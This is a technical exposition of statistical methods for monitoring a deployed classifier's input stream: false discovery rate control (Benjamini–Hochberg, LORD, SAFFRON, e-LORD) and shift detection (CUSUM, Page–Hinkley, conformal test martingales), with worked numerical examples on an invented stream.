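Suppose a batch of ten has the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.09 and six larger than 0.2, and the target is 10 per cent. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is within its limit and no later one is, so the procedure flags three inputs. If the two smallest p-values had instead been larger than 0.2, the procedure would have flagged nothing, because the limit for 0.025 would have been 0.01.

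Benjamini–Hochberg sets its limits by estimating the share of flags that are wrong. Among m inputs, at most about m·u normal ones should have p-values at or below a threshold u, so if the monitor raises k flags at that threshold, the estimated share of wrong flags is m·u/k. The procedure picks the largest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below α.

Conformal p-values complicate the proof because they all depend on the same reference set. If the set has too few high scores, every p-value in the batch tends to be too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds under this dependence, on average over reference sets. Some other methods do fail, including Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. When the batch is three times as large as a large reference set, a version designed for a 5 per cent false-alarm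 rate has an actual rate of 20.5 per cent.

The limited resolution of conformal p-values is a serious problem when anomalies are rare. Suppose the invented monitor has 9,999 reference scores, a target of 10 per cent and a batch of 50,000. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is within the procedure's limit only if at least 50 inputs have it. On a typical day, 40 anomalies and five normal inputs would score above the whole reference set. Those 45 inputs are too few, so the procedure would flag none of them. With 99,999 reference scores, it would flag about 44 inputs, four of them normal.

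Bates and colleagues tested ordinary and adjusted p-values on seven public data sets. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, which looks for points that are easy to separate from the rest, and aimed for a false discovery rate of 20 per cent. They also used a common refinement of Benjamini–Hochberg that estimates the share of normal inputs in the batch. The table gives results for four of the data sets. Its first two columns of figures show the false discovery rate reached or exceeded in the worst tenth of reference sets.

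| Data set | Worst tenth, ordinary | Worst tenth, adjusted | Anomalies caught, ordinary | Anomalies caught, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

The adjustment reduced detections only slightly on the credit card and shuttle data, where the score separated anomalies well. On the digits data, it missed more than three-quarters of the anomalies detected with the ordinary p-values. An owner with a small reference set and a mediocre score might therefore benefit more from collecting additional normal data than from adjusting the p-values. The tests were also easier than most monitoring because a tenth of the inputs in each test set were anomalous.

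### An error budget for an endless stream

A bank that must approve or block each payment immediately cannot wait for a daily batch. Online methods set a threshold α_t for input t using only earlier decisions. Each test uses part of a budget of permitted errors, and each flag, or discovery, restores some of it.

One of these methods, LORD, keeps

(α₁ + α₂ + … + α_t) / max(1, number of flags so far) ≤ α.

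A normal input tested at threshold α_t has at most an α_t chance of being flagged. The sum of the thresholds so far is therefore a conservative estimate of the number of false flags, and dividing it by the total number of flags gives an estimate of the share that are false.

To divide the budget over time, the owner picks decreasing weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that add up to 1, and an initial budget s₀ below α. If τ₁, τ₂, … are the times of the flags, the version known as LORD++ sets

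α_t = s₀γ_t + (α − s₀)γ_{t−τ₁} + αγ_{t−τ₂} + αγ_{t−τ₃} + …,

where each term after the first counts only once its flag has occurred. Every flag after the first thus pays for future thresholds that add up to α.

Suppose α = 0.1, s₀ = 0.05, and the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first threshold is 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025, the second is 0.0125, and the third is 0.00625. The third input has a p-value of 0.004, which is below its threshold, so the monitor flags it. The fourth threshold is the sum of 0.05 × 1/16 from the initial budget and 0.05 × 1/2 from the flag, or about 0.028.

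| Input | p-value | Threshold | Decision | Estimated share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0250 | No flag | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | No flag | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.0063 | Flag | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0281 | Flag | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.0641 | No flag | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.0320 | No flag | 0.084 |

Whether the monitor flags an input now depends on the inputs before it. The monitor flags the fourth input, which has a p-value of 0.02, but would not have flagged the same p-value in second place. It would have flagged the sixth input, with a p-value of 0.05, if that input had arrived fifth.

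SAFFRON, a later method, uses the budget differently. With its usual setting, it deducts twice an input's threshold if the p-value is above 0.5, and nothing otherwise. For normal inputs, the average deduction is about equal to the threshold, because about half of their p-values are above 0.5. Anomalies usually have small p-values, so they usually use none of the budget, which leaves more for other tests when anomalies are common. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) found in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that SAFFRON was only slightly better than LORD when anomalies were common, and no better when they were rare.

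### When discoveries are rare

Both methods were designed for streams with frequent discoveries. If none occur for a long time, the thresholds fall towards zero and the monitor can no longer flag anything, a failure known as alpha-death.

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses weights proportional to j^(−1.6) for the j-th input after a flag. With these weights and a 10 per cent target, the LORD threshold falls to around one in a million by 1,000 inputs after the last flag. Anomalies in the invented stream are also 1,000 inputs apart on average. At that threshold, a monitor using conformal p-values would need about a million reference scores, or 20 days of traffic, to flag even the most extreme anomaly.

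Rebjock and colleagues tackled alpha-death by letting the method gradually forget its past. An event t inputs ago counts with weight δᵗ, where δ is slightly below 1, and the method controls the expected value of

(weighted false flags) / (weighted flags + η),

where η is a small positive constant. In their version of LORD, the threshold never falls below αη(1 − δ), however long ago the last flag was.

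They tested this on simulated streams of 20,000 values, with 100 streams for each share of anomalies from 0.01 to 90 per cent. The target was 10 per cent and δ was 0.99. As anomalies became rarer, the standard methods soon caught almost none. The forgetful versions still caught a substantial fraction and kept the weighted rate under control, but the ordinary false discovery rate rose.

A calculation for the invented stream suggests how large this rise can be. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the lowest threshold is 0.001, which produces about 50 false flags a day. If the monitor also catches 40 anomalies, more than half of its flags are wrong. The weighted rate can still be below 10 per cent because a flag loses half its weight after 69 inputs, or about two minutes. At most moments there are no recent flags, so the fraction is close to zero, which lowers the average. An owner who wants 90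 per cent of the day's flags to be right cannot rely on this guarantee.

Rebjock and colleagues also found that the forgetful methods balanced missed anomalies against false flags about as well as a fixed threshold did. They claim that the forgetful methods have the advantage of letting the user set a target without labelled anomalies. However, the target applies to the weighted rate.

The test on real data used the Server Machine Dataset, in which 4.16 per cent of the time points are anomalous. It compared each reading with a bell curve fitted to the previous readings and, because each time point has several measurements, kept the smallest p-value. None of the methods controlled the ordinary false discovery rate very precisely, though they controlled the weighted rate much better. This may be partly because the smallest of several p-values is low too often, even when all the measurements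 are normal.

### Streams in which inputs depend on one another

The proofs for LORD and SAFFRON require p-values that are independent or dependent only in a particular positive way. Readings taken close together in time often violate this condition. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value, given all earlier decisions, is at most 1 when the input is normal. One example is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the input is under a model of anomalies than under a model of normal inputs.

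A larger e-value is stronger evidence that an input is anomalous, and the monitor flags an input when its e-value is at least 1/α_t. A normal input's e-value reaches that threshold with probability at most α_t, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1.

e-LORD, the e-value version of LORD, also accounts for past tests more conservatively. LORD divides the sum of all thresholds by the latest number of flags and keeps the result below α, so each new flag shrinks the contribution of every earlier test and allows higher thresholds later. But if inputs are dependent, one false flag may lead to several more, and each of these would raise later thresholds further. e-LORD instead divides each test's threshold by one plus the number of flags before that test, and keeps the sum of these terms below α. A new flag reduces the terms for later tests but leaves those for earlier tests unchanged.

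Zhang and colleagues simulated streams of 500 values in which neighbouring values had a correlation of 0.5, with a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent. SAFFRON greatly exceeded the target. LORD++ stayed within it, although there is no proof that it always will on such streams. e-LORD also stayed within it and detected many more anomalies than e-LOND, an earlier e-value method.

Zhang and colleagues also analysed half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers from July 2014 to January 2015, with five marked events, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a target of 10 per cent, e-LORD flagged 47 time points, of which 8.5 per cent were outside the marked periods. e-LOND flagged 33, of which 6.1 per cent were outside. This shows e-LORD's gain over e-LOND on one record, but it does not test whether the method tolerates dependence between values, because they first removed the trend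 and seasonal pattern and assumed that the remaining values were independent.

e-LORD's budget only shrinks, which is a drawback for an endless stream. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the initial spending rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the total number of tests, but a deployed monitor has no such total. They also offer a version that gradually gives older tests less weight, which controls a weighted rate similar to the one Rebjock and colleagues use.

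### Using labels that arrive later

Reviewers sometimes find out whether an input was anomalous, and Lu and colleagues use this information to adjust later tests. Testing a true anomaly cannot cause a false flag, so when an input turns out to be anomalous, their method removes its threshold from the sum in LORD's estimate and adds that amount to the thresholds of later tests.

The refund depends on which inputs get labels. If reviewers check only flagged inputs, the LORD version still gains, but the SAFFRON version gains nothing because flagged inputs have small p-values, for which it deducts nothing. In simulations of 1,000 tests, label delays of 10 and 100 inputs reduced the benefit without removing it. The thirty-day delay in the earlier hypothetical stream is 15,000 times as long as the 100-input delay.

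Lu and colleagues also tested the method on four real data sets. One task was to identify high earners, who made up 25 per cent of the data, with a target false discovery rate of 30 per cent. SAFFRON with feedback found 15.1 per cent of them, ordinary SAFFRON found 3.1 per cent, and LORD++ found 0.1 per cent. But the feedback method also used labels to choose the best of three prediction models at each step, while the other two methods used a model picked at random, so the refund may account for only part of the improvement.

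Refunds would be much smaller if anomalies were rare. The cases to be found made up 25 to 69 per cent of the four real data sets and at least 10 per cent of the simulated data. In the invented stream, even perfect and immediate labels would allow refunds for only 50 of each day's 50,000 tests.

Labels can also keep the reference set up to date. Lu and colleagues add every input confirmed as normal to the reference set before ranking the next one. If the normal inputs are exchangeable and every input is labeled immediately, the p-values of normal inputs are independent. If reviewers label only flagged inputs, this method would add only normal inputs with high scores, so later anomalies would look less unusual by comparison.

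### What breaks the guarantees

When inputs depend on earlier ones, the share of wrong flags can exceed the target. Lu and colleagues simulated streams in blocks of ten values, with a correlation of 0.8 within each block. SAFFRON and their own basic methods exceeded the permitted rate, but corrected versions that leave the most recent flags out of the calculation stayed within it. Rebjock and colleagues similarly delay the reward for a flag by L inputs. Both corrections assume that inputs more than a known distance apart are independent, which may not hold during a long burst.

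A burst of anomalies makes false flags more likely just after it ends, even if every flag in the burst is correct. Suppose LORD flags 40 anomalies in a row in the invented stream, with a 10 per cent target and the weights of Lu and colleagues. The threshold for the next input is then about 0.09, so a normal input has a 9 per cent chance of being flagged. The method permits this because a 10 per cent target leaves room for about four wrong flags alongside 40 correct ones. Those wrong flags are likely to come while an operator is trying to tell whether the burst has ended.

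A stale reference set also raises the share of wrong flags. Suppose the scores of normal inputs have risen since the owner collected the set, so that very small p-values are five times as common among them as they should be. With a fixed threshold of 0.000088, the invented monitor would raise about 22 false flags a day instead of four. Benjamini–Hochberg would raise about 40, because the additional small p-values loosen its threshold and it then flags still more normal inputs. With 40 correct flags a day, half of its flags would be wrong despite the 10 per cent target.

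After a complete shift, no input comes from the reference distribution, so every flag is correct by definition and the false discovery rate is zero. But the monitor may raise 50,000 flags a day. The operator needs a single alarm that the stream has shifted, which a test martingale built on the same p-values can provide.

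## Detecting a sustained shift

A slight shift can leave every input looking normal on its own. If anomaly scores rise a little across the whole stream, few cross the threshold for single anomalies, and the change is visible only across many scores. Shift detectors add up this weak evidence and raise an alarm when the total crosses a separate threshold.

### Comparing two windows

The simplest detector compares a window of the most recent w scores with a window of earlier, normal ones, and raises an alarm if the averages differ by more than chance would explain. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ, the average of w independent scores has a standard deviation of σ/√w. A longer window can therefore reveal a smaller shift, but it takes longer to fill with shifted inputs.

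Suppose that σ is 0.1 in the invented stream, that the owner knows the normal average precisely, and that the threshold is four standard deviations of the window's average. With a window of 100 inputs, the threshold is a rise of 0.04. A shift that raises scores by 0.1 crosses it after about 40 inputs, but a shift of 0.02 raises the window's average only halfway to the threshold. With a window of 2,500 inputs, the threshold is 0.008. The smaller shift crosses it after about 1,000 inputs, but the larger one takes about 200 inputs instead of 40.

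Repeating the comparison also produces more false alarms. A test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about five a day if the owner applied it to each of the day's 500 separate windows of 100 inputs.

Comparing averages misses any shift that leaves the average unchanged. Kernel tests compare whole distributions by measuring the similarity between pairs of inputs. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) note in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that comparing all the pairs takes a lot of computation, and that the performance of many faster versions depends on settings such as the window length. Some detectors reduce this dependence by running several window lengths at once.

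### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, needs no window length. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. It keeps a running total S, which starts at 0, and updates it with each new score x:

S = max(0, S + x − k).

A CUSUM detector keeps a running total S. For each input, it adds x − k to S, where x is the number of standard deviations by which the input's score exceeds the normal average and k is an allowance. If the result is negative, it sets S to zero. It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Subtracting k makes S tend to fall while the stream is normal. Because S cannot go below zero, a long normal period does not build up a deficit that a later shift would have to overcome.

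This invented example uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Input | Score x | Total S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The seventh input triggers the alarm, although no score is more than 2.1 standard deviations above average. If normal scores follow a bell curve, about one in 56 is higher than that.

Owners often set k to half the shift they want to detect. For bell-curve scores whose average rises by d standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio of shifted to unshifted scores is d(x − d/2), so x − d/2 is proportional to the evidence from each input. Liu and colleagues describe CUSUM as starting a new test at every input and raising an alarm when the strongest test crosses the threshold. If the designer knows both distributions and uses the exact likelihood ratio, CUSUM has the shortest possible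 worst-case delay for its average run length.

For independent scores that follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives an average run length of about 940 inputs between false alarms when k is 0.5 and h is 5, or more than 50 false alarms a day in the invented stream. Raising h to about 13.6 lengthens the average run to 5 million inputs, or 100 days, while the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows only from about 10 inputs to 27. Real scores often include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, and one such value can trigger the alarm.

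The Page–Hinkley test is closely related to CUSUM, but compares each score with the running average of the stream. It subtracts an allowance from each difference, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the sum climbs more than h above its lowest point so far. The test can start without a reference set. But after a shift, the running average moves towards the new scores, so a weak shift missed at first becomes harder to detect.

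### Betting against the null hypothesis

To set h for a given false-alarm rate, the owner has to know or assume how normal scores vary. A conformal test martingale avoids this by using p-values instead of the scores.

The method imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A p-value of p multiplies the wealth by

1 + e(p − 0.5),

where e is the bet. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, let e be −1, 0 or 1. A bet of −1 gains when the p-value is below 0.5, a bet of 1 gains when it is above 0.5, and 0 means no bet. After t inputs, the wealth M_t is the product of all t factors. While nothing has changed, p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, so each factor averages 1 and the game is fair. The gambler can choose each bet from the earlier p-values without making the game unfair.

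Multiplying the factors also requires that earlier p-values do not help predict the next one. To ensure this, the standard version adds each new score to the reference pool, ranks it among all scores so far, and breaks ties at random. The resulting p-values are independent and uniform if the scores are exchangeable, as Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recount.

The detector raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, states that

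P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

while nothing has changed. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching a wealth of 100. In a fair game, stopping early cannot raise the expected wealth above its starting value of 1. If the gambler had more than a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, the expected wealth would exceed 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

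Suppose the gambler always bets e = −1, the threshold is 100, and a shift makes the p-values uniform between 0 and 0.5. Each factor is then between 1 and 1.5, and its logarithm averages about 0.216. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the alarm sounds after about 22 inputs, or less than 40 seconds of the invented stream. If the p-values become uniform between 0 and 0.9, the average logarithm is only 0.016, and the alarm sounds after about 280 inputs. A lone anomaly cannot raise the wealth from 1 to 100, because no factor exceeds 1.5 and the increase therefore takes at least 12 inputs.

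The owner usually does not know how a shift will change the p-values. A shift may make inputs look more typical, for example when a frozen camera repeats an ordinary frame. The gambler can prepare for this by splitting the wealth between bets of −1 and 1. The game stays fair because a mixture of fair games is also fair.

Neither bet detects a change that leaves the average p-value at 0.5. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) simulated scores whose standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5 while their average stayed the same. After 1,000 shifted inputs, detectors that bet on the average rank had found almost none of these changes, while a detector that bet on whether scores fell in the tails or near the middle had found nearly all of them. Splitting the starting wealth equally between the two kinds of bet guarantees at least half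 the wealth that the better one would have reached alone.

In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vovk, Petej and colleagues proposed running such a martingale on top of a prediction model to detect when it needs retraining. But the martingale detects any departure from exchangeability, including harmless daily cycles. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines a related problem with models that keep learning, whose updates can change the scores even when the inputs stay the same.

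### Two guarantees about false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whereas CUSUM is usually set for a chosen average run length, the expected wait until a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that a detector cannot offer both a finite average run length and a chance of false alarm below 1, because any chance of never raising a false alarm makes the expected wait infinite.

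The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses the same bets to guarantee an average run length. It adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1 at every input and keeps track of their total wealth R:

R_t = (R_{t−1} + 1) × (1 + e(p_t − 0.5)).

It raises an alarm when R reaches γ. While nothing has changed, the bets are fair and leave R unchanged on average, so R grows by an average of 1 per input as new gamblers join. The expected value of R at the alarm therefore equals the expected number of inputs until then, which is the average run length. Since R is at least γ at the alarm, the average run length is also at least γ.

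The martingale version of CUSUM uses the largest wealth among the gamblers instead of the sum. E-detectors generalise both procedures to other measures of evidence that are e-values no matter when the monitor stops.

A long average run length does not by itself rule out early false alarms. If a detector raised a false alarm at the first input half the time and after 10 million inputs the other half, its average run length would be about 5 million. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that their procedures also limit the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs to m/γ. With γ at 5 million, the chance of a false alarm on the first day of the invented stream is at most 1 per cent.

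They consider the limit on any false alarm appropriate when even one would be unacceptable, and an average run length appropriate when occasional false alarms are tolerable. For the invented classifier, the stricter limit might suit a detector that shuts the system down automatically, and an average run length one that alerts staff to check it.

### When shifted inputs join the reference pool

Adding every new score to the reference pool makes the p-values independent but weakens the evidence after a shift, because shifted scores enter the pool and make later ones look ordinary. Shaer, Bar and colleagues call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026).

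Suppose the pool holds 1,000 normal scores and every score after the shift is higher than all of them. The p-values start close to 0, then average about 0.045 after 100 shifted inputs, 0.25 after 1,000, and 0.45 after 9,000. A shift this large would trigger an alarm long before then. But a weaker shift might lower the average p-value by only 0.02 at first. Even with ideal bets, the wealth would then typically grow only about elevenfold before the evidence faded, so it would probably never reach 100. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in simulated label shifts that a large fraction of conformal test martingales failed to detect the change.

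Contamination affects early shifts most, because the pool then holds few normal scores. Keeping the reference set fixed would prevent contamination, but its sampling error would then affect every p-value. With 1,000 reference scores, the average p-value of normal inputs typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009. A gambler who learned to exploit a bias of that size could reach a wealth of 100 after about 9,000 inputs, which is less than a fifth of a day in the invented stream, even though no shift had occurred.

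Shaer and colleagues keep the reference set fixed and charge the gambler for each bet. Apart from a scaling constant, the factor becomes

1 + e(p − 0.5) − |e|ε.

The charge ε is a limit on how far the rankings from the reference set can be from the true ones. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

for n reference scores, where δ is the chance that the set is so unrepresentative that the limit fails. With 1,000 scores and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.043. Any shift that changes the average p-value by less than this stays hidden, however long the monitor runs. For bell-curve scores, that covers any change in the average of less than about 0.15 standard deviations.

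Even a shift slightly above this limit takes much longer to detect. In the earlier example, p-values between 0 and 0.9 average 0.45, which is 0.05 below the average without a shift. With the charge, even the best constant bet would take about 12,500 inputs to reach 100, instead of 280. With 100,000 reference scores, the charge falls to 0.0043 and the delay to about 300 inputs.

Some changes affect too few inputs for this method to detect. If daily anomalies in the invented stream doubled from 50 to 100, the average p-value would fall by at most 0.0005. Reducing the charge to that level would take about 7.4 million reference scores, or 148 days of traffic. To detect this change, an owner should instead run CUSUM on the flags, counting each flagged input as 1 and every other input as 0.

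The false-alarm guarantee of Shaer and colleagues applies to the particular reference set in use, unless that set is unrepresentative. Liu and colleagues calculate that the overall chance of a false alarm can be as high as α + (1 − α)δ, where α is the false-alarm limit for a representative set and δ is the chance of getting an unrepresentative one. If both are 5 per cent, the overall chance can reach 9.75 per cent, so an owner who wants 5 per cent overall has to set both lower.

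Shaer and colleagues compared their method with the standard martingale on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise. The score was the entropy of an image classifier's output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. With 500 or more reference scores, their method detected damage faster overall. With 100 reference scores, the standard martingale did better because their method's charge was too large.

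Kuang and Xia found a way to use a fixed reference set without the charge. A new score can fall in any of n + 1 places among n reference scores. While nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th new score falls in place j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t),

where N_j is the number of earlier new scores that fell there. A place that has already received many scores is probably a wide gap, so it is likely to receive more. Betting against these exact probabilities keeps the game fair.

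They repeated nine simulations from Shaer and colleagues, using 1,000 reference scores, and counted the inputs each method needed to detect 80 per cent of shifts. Their method needed 10 to 23 per cent fewer than the method with the charge. In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the advantage was much larger for small reference sets.

| Reference scores | Kuang and Xia | Standard martingale | Shaer and colleagues |
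|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 inputs | 176 inputs | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 inputs | 61 inputs | 3,757 inputs |
| 50 | 20 inputs | 40 inputs | 94 inputs |

Kuang and Xia's guarantee is weaker than that of Shaer and colleagues in that it holds only on average over reference sets. Evidence fades in their method too, because the probabilities adapt to the new scores. If a shift is present from the start, the expected signal from each input falls by half after about n inputs.

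They also prove that a small reference set limits every method that makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores. Data from the new stream can reveal its own distribution but add no information about the old one. With 1,000 reference scores, a 5 per cent chance of false alarm and a normal distribution whose mean shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, no such method can detect the shift more than about 47 per cent of the time. The limit rises above 99 per cent for a shift of 0.15 standard deviations, so the penalty in Shaer and colleagues' method makes it miss some shifts that other methods could detect.

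### Finding shifts that come late

Deployed models often run normally for a long time before a shift. A gambler who keeps betting during that time usually loses almost everything, even in a fair game, because a few extremely lucky runs keep the average wealth at 1 while typical wealth shrinks. With e = −1, the typical loss is about 4 per cent per input.

After one normal day in the invented stream, the wealth would typically be about 10⁻⁹⁸². If the p-values then became uniform between 0 and 0.5, the wealth would take about 10,500 inputs, or five hours, to reach 100, even without contamination. Detecting the same shift at the start of the stream takes 22 inputs.

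Smaller bets lose wealth more slowly. Shaer and colleagues choose each bet with a learning algorithm and set it to zero whenever it falls below a cut-off. Liu and colleagues object that this cut-off also slows the reaction to a real shift. They add that the best cut-off depends on how long the normal period will last, which the owner does not know.

Their solution is to divide the initial wealth among gamblers who start at different times. Each gambler holds a share in cash until its starting input, so one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The shares must add up to 1 to preserve the limit on false alarms. The gambler who starts at input s receives

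π_s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)),

which decreases slowly enough to leave something for late starters.

After one day of the invented stream, the gambler who starts next holds about 0.00000012 of the initial wealth. That share has to grow by a factor of about 840 million to reach 100, but this takes only about 95 inputs under the shift to p-values between 0 and 0.5. A gambler who starts after 100 normal days would need about 120 inputs. Both counts are for a gambler who knows to bet e = −1 and pays no charge.

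Because a gambler may not know the right bet, Liu and colleagues divide each gambler's wealth over every possible mixture of three investments: cash, the most aggressive bet on higher p-values, and the most aggressive bet on lower ones. This method, called a universal portfolio, comes from investment theory. After m inputs, its wealth is at least 1/(2m + 1) of what the best constant mixture would have earned. In the example, finding the right bet would add about 25 inputs to the delay.

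Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also restart the betting at every input, and show that the guarantee depends on how much money each new gambler receives. If every gambler receives 1, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the detector has a guaranteed average run length. If the amounts add up to no more than 1, the detector has a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm. In a simulation of the second case, restarting reduced the median delay by a factor of up to about 350, with the largest reductions for late shifts.

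Restarts cannot remove the logarithmic growth in delay that comes with a limit on any false alarm. The detector has to spread the permitted chance α over an endless stream, so less and less remains for each later period. Liu and colleagues prove that for every large t, there is some shift time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least of order

ln(t/α) / D,

where D is again the average evidence from one shifted input. The delay of their own method grows at the same logarithmic rate.

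Tests of the restarting method used simulated bell-curve scores and ImageNet-C, with normal periods of different lengths before the shift. In one simulation, scores shifted by one standard deviation. The method of Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 inputs when the shift was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal inputs. The restarting method detected 90 per cent of these late shifts within 72 inputs, compared with 245 for Shaer and colleagues' method. Across the simulations, the restarting method's delay grew by only two to four inputs each time the normal period became about 2.7 times as long.

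On ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference scores, the restarting method took a median of 51 inputs to detect damage that began after 8,000 undamaged pictures, while the method of Shaer and colleagues took 245. Both older methods were faster when the damage began after 125 pictures, because they placed no bets during warm-up and so lost little wealth before the shift. The standard martingale raised false alarms in 10 per cent of runs with 4,000 reference scores and normal periods of at least 500 pictures, twice the intended rate.

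These tests cover much shorter periods than most deployments. In the invented stream, 8,000 inputs arrive in less than four hours. The full calculation needs memory that grows with the square of the number of inputs, so one day would require storing roughly 2.5 billion numbers. An owner could reduce the memory needed by giving each gambler a short fixed list of bets and updating one total per bet, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts formula. Each input would then take a constant amount of computation, but the detector might react more slowly when the best bet was not on the list.

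## Telling isolated anomalies, bursts and sustained shifts apart

A shift detector adds up evidence from many inputs, but one extreme input can be enough to trigger an alarm. In the invented stream, with 50 anomalous inputs a day, the detector could raise 50 alarms a day even when the distribution hasn't changed. Limiting how much any one input can contribute prevents these alarms but slows the detection of real shifts. Bursts can still trigger alarms, so an operator also has to check whether the anomalous inputs continue, where they come from and whether they resemble one another.

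### How one outlier triggers an alarm

Suppose a CUSUM detector has k = 0.5 and h = 5, and its total S is 0. An input that scores 10 standard deviations above average raises S to 9.5 and triggers the alarm. If the owner clips scores at 2, so that any higher score counts as 2, one input can add at most 1.5. Three extreme inputs in a row then raise S to 4.5, and only a fourth triggers the alarm.

Clipping also delays detection of real shifts. A shift of 10 standard deviations takes four inputs to detect instead of one. After a shift of one standard deviation, if the scores follow a bell curve, S rises by an average of 0.42 per input instead of 0.5, so the alarm comes after about 12 inputs instead of 10. The owner can remove part of this delay by lowering h, because clipping makes false alarms rarer.

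A burst of four extreme inputs still triggers the alarm. To keep a burst of 40 from triggering it, the owner would have to raise the alarm threshold h above 60. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take about 144 inputs.

In a betting detector, the effect of an outlier depends on the bet. A bounded bet, such as the factor 1 + e(p − 0.5), needs at least 12 strange inputs to reach an alarm at 100. The power bet instead multiplies the wealth by

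0.5 p^(−0.5).

This bet is also fair, because its factor averages 1 when p-values are uniform, but the factor has no upper limit. A p-value of 0.0001 multiplies the wealth by 50. If the wealth was 1 before, a p-value of 0.0625 or less on the next input triggers the alarm, and one normal input in 16 has a p-value that low.

The power bet typically loses about 18 per cent of the wealth on each normal input, so the gain from a lone outlier is gone after about 20 normal inputs. Anomalies 1,000 inputs apart therefore do not add up, but two in quick succession can cause an alarm.

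The choice of bet determines how much a single anomaly counts as evidence of a shift. If every input after a shift has a p-value of 0.0001, the power bet needs two inputs to reach 100 and the bounded bet needs 12. After the milder shift, where p-values fall between 0 and 0.5, the power bet needs about 30 inputs and the bounded bet about 22.

If the owner has removed every anomaly from the reference set, the everyday anomalies in the stream count as departures from normal, and the guarantee on false alarms does not cover them. The owner can keep a cleaned reference set for flagging single inputs and a second set, with the usual share of anomalies, for detecting shifts. The guarantee then covers everyday anomalies as long as they arrive independently, so it does not cover bursts.

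### Why bounded losses resist outliers

Fearnhead and Rigaill trace the problem to the loss function, which measures how badly a value fits the level around it. Their method divides a record into segments, each with its own level θ, and looks for the division that minimises

(sum of the losses in all segments) + β × (number of segments),

where β is a penalty that discourages unnecessary segments.

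With squared error, the loss for a value y is (y − θ)², which has no upper limit. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the penalty β for each change is 14. An outlier 10 units from the current level adds 100 to the total loss if it stays in the segment. Putting it in its own segment, with a change before and after it, adds two penalties, or 28, so the method reports two changes because of one outlier. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that every unbounded loss of this general form has the same weakness once an outlier is extreme enough.

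They recommend the biweight loss, which is the smaller of (y − θ)² and K². With K = 3, an outlier adds at most 9 to the total loss, so a lone outlier stays in its segment.

With this loss, the classification also depends on later data. Suppose two outliers in a row have nearly the same value. While they are the latest data, keeping them in the old segment adds 18 to the objective that the method minimizes, and starting a new segment adds about 14, so the method reports a change. If the stream then returns to its old level, giving them their own segment would add about 28, so the method reclassifies them as outliers.

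The drawback is that every reported segment must contain more than β/K² readings. For the borehole probe, Fearnhead and Rigaill set K to two standard deviations of the noise and β to 70 times its variance, so a segment needs at least 18 readings. The method found all the obvious changes of rock and reported none at the clusters of bad readings. It detected most changes 21 to 27 readings after they happened and the faintest one after 40. In simulations, it did poorly when real segments were only slightly longer than the minimum.

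Deleting extreme inputs before they reach a CUSUM detector would leave it with nothing to add up after a large shift, when every input is extreme. Fearnhead and Rigaill note that the biweight loss has this effect in a CUSUM-type test, which adds up the slope of the loss. The biweight loss is flat beyond K, so its slope there is zero. The Huber loss grows linearly beyond K, so its slope there is constant, and using it in the test is equivalent to clipping extreme inputs rather than deleting them.

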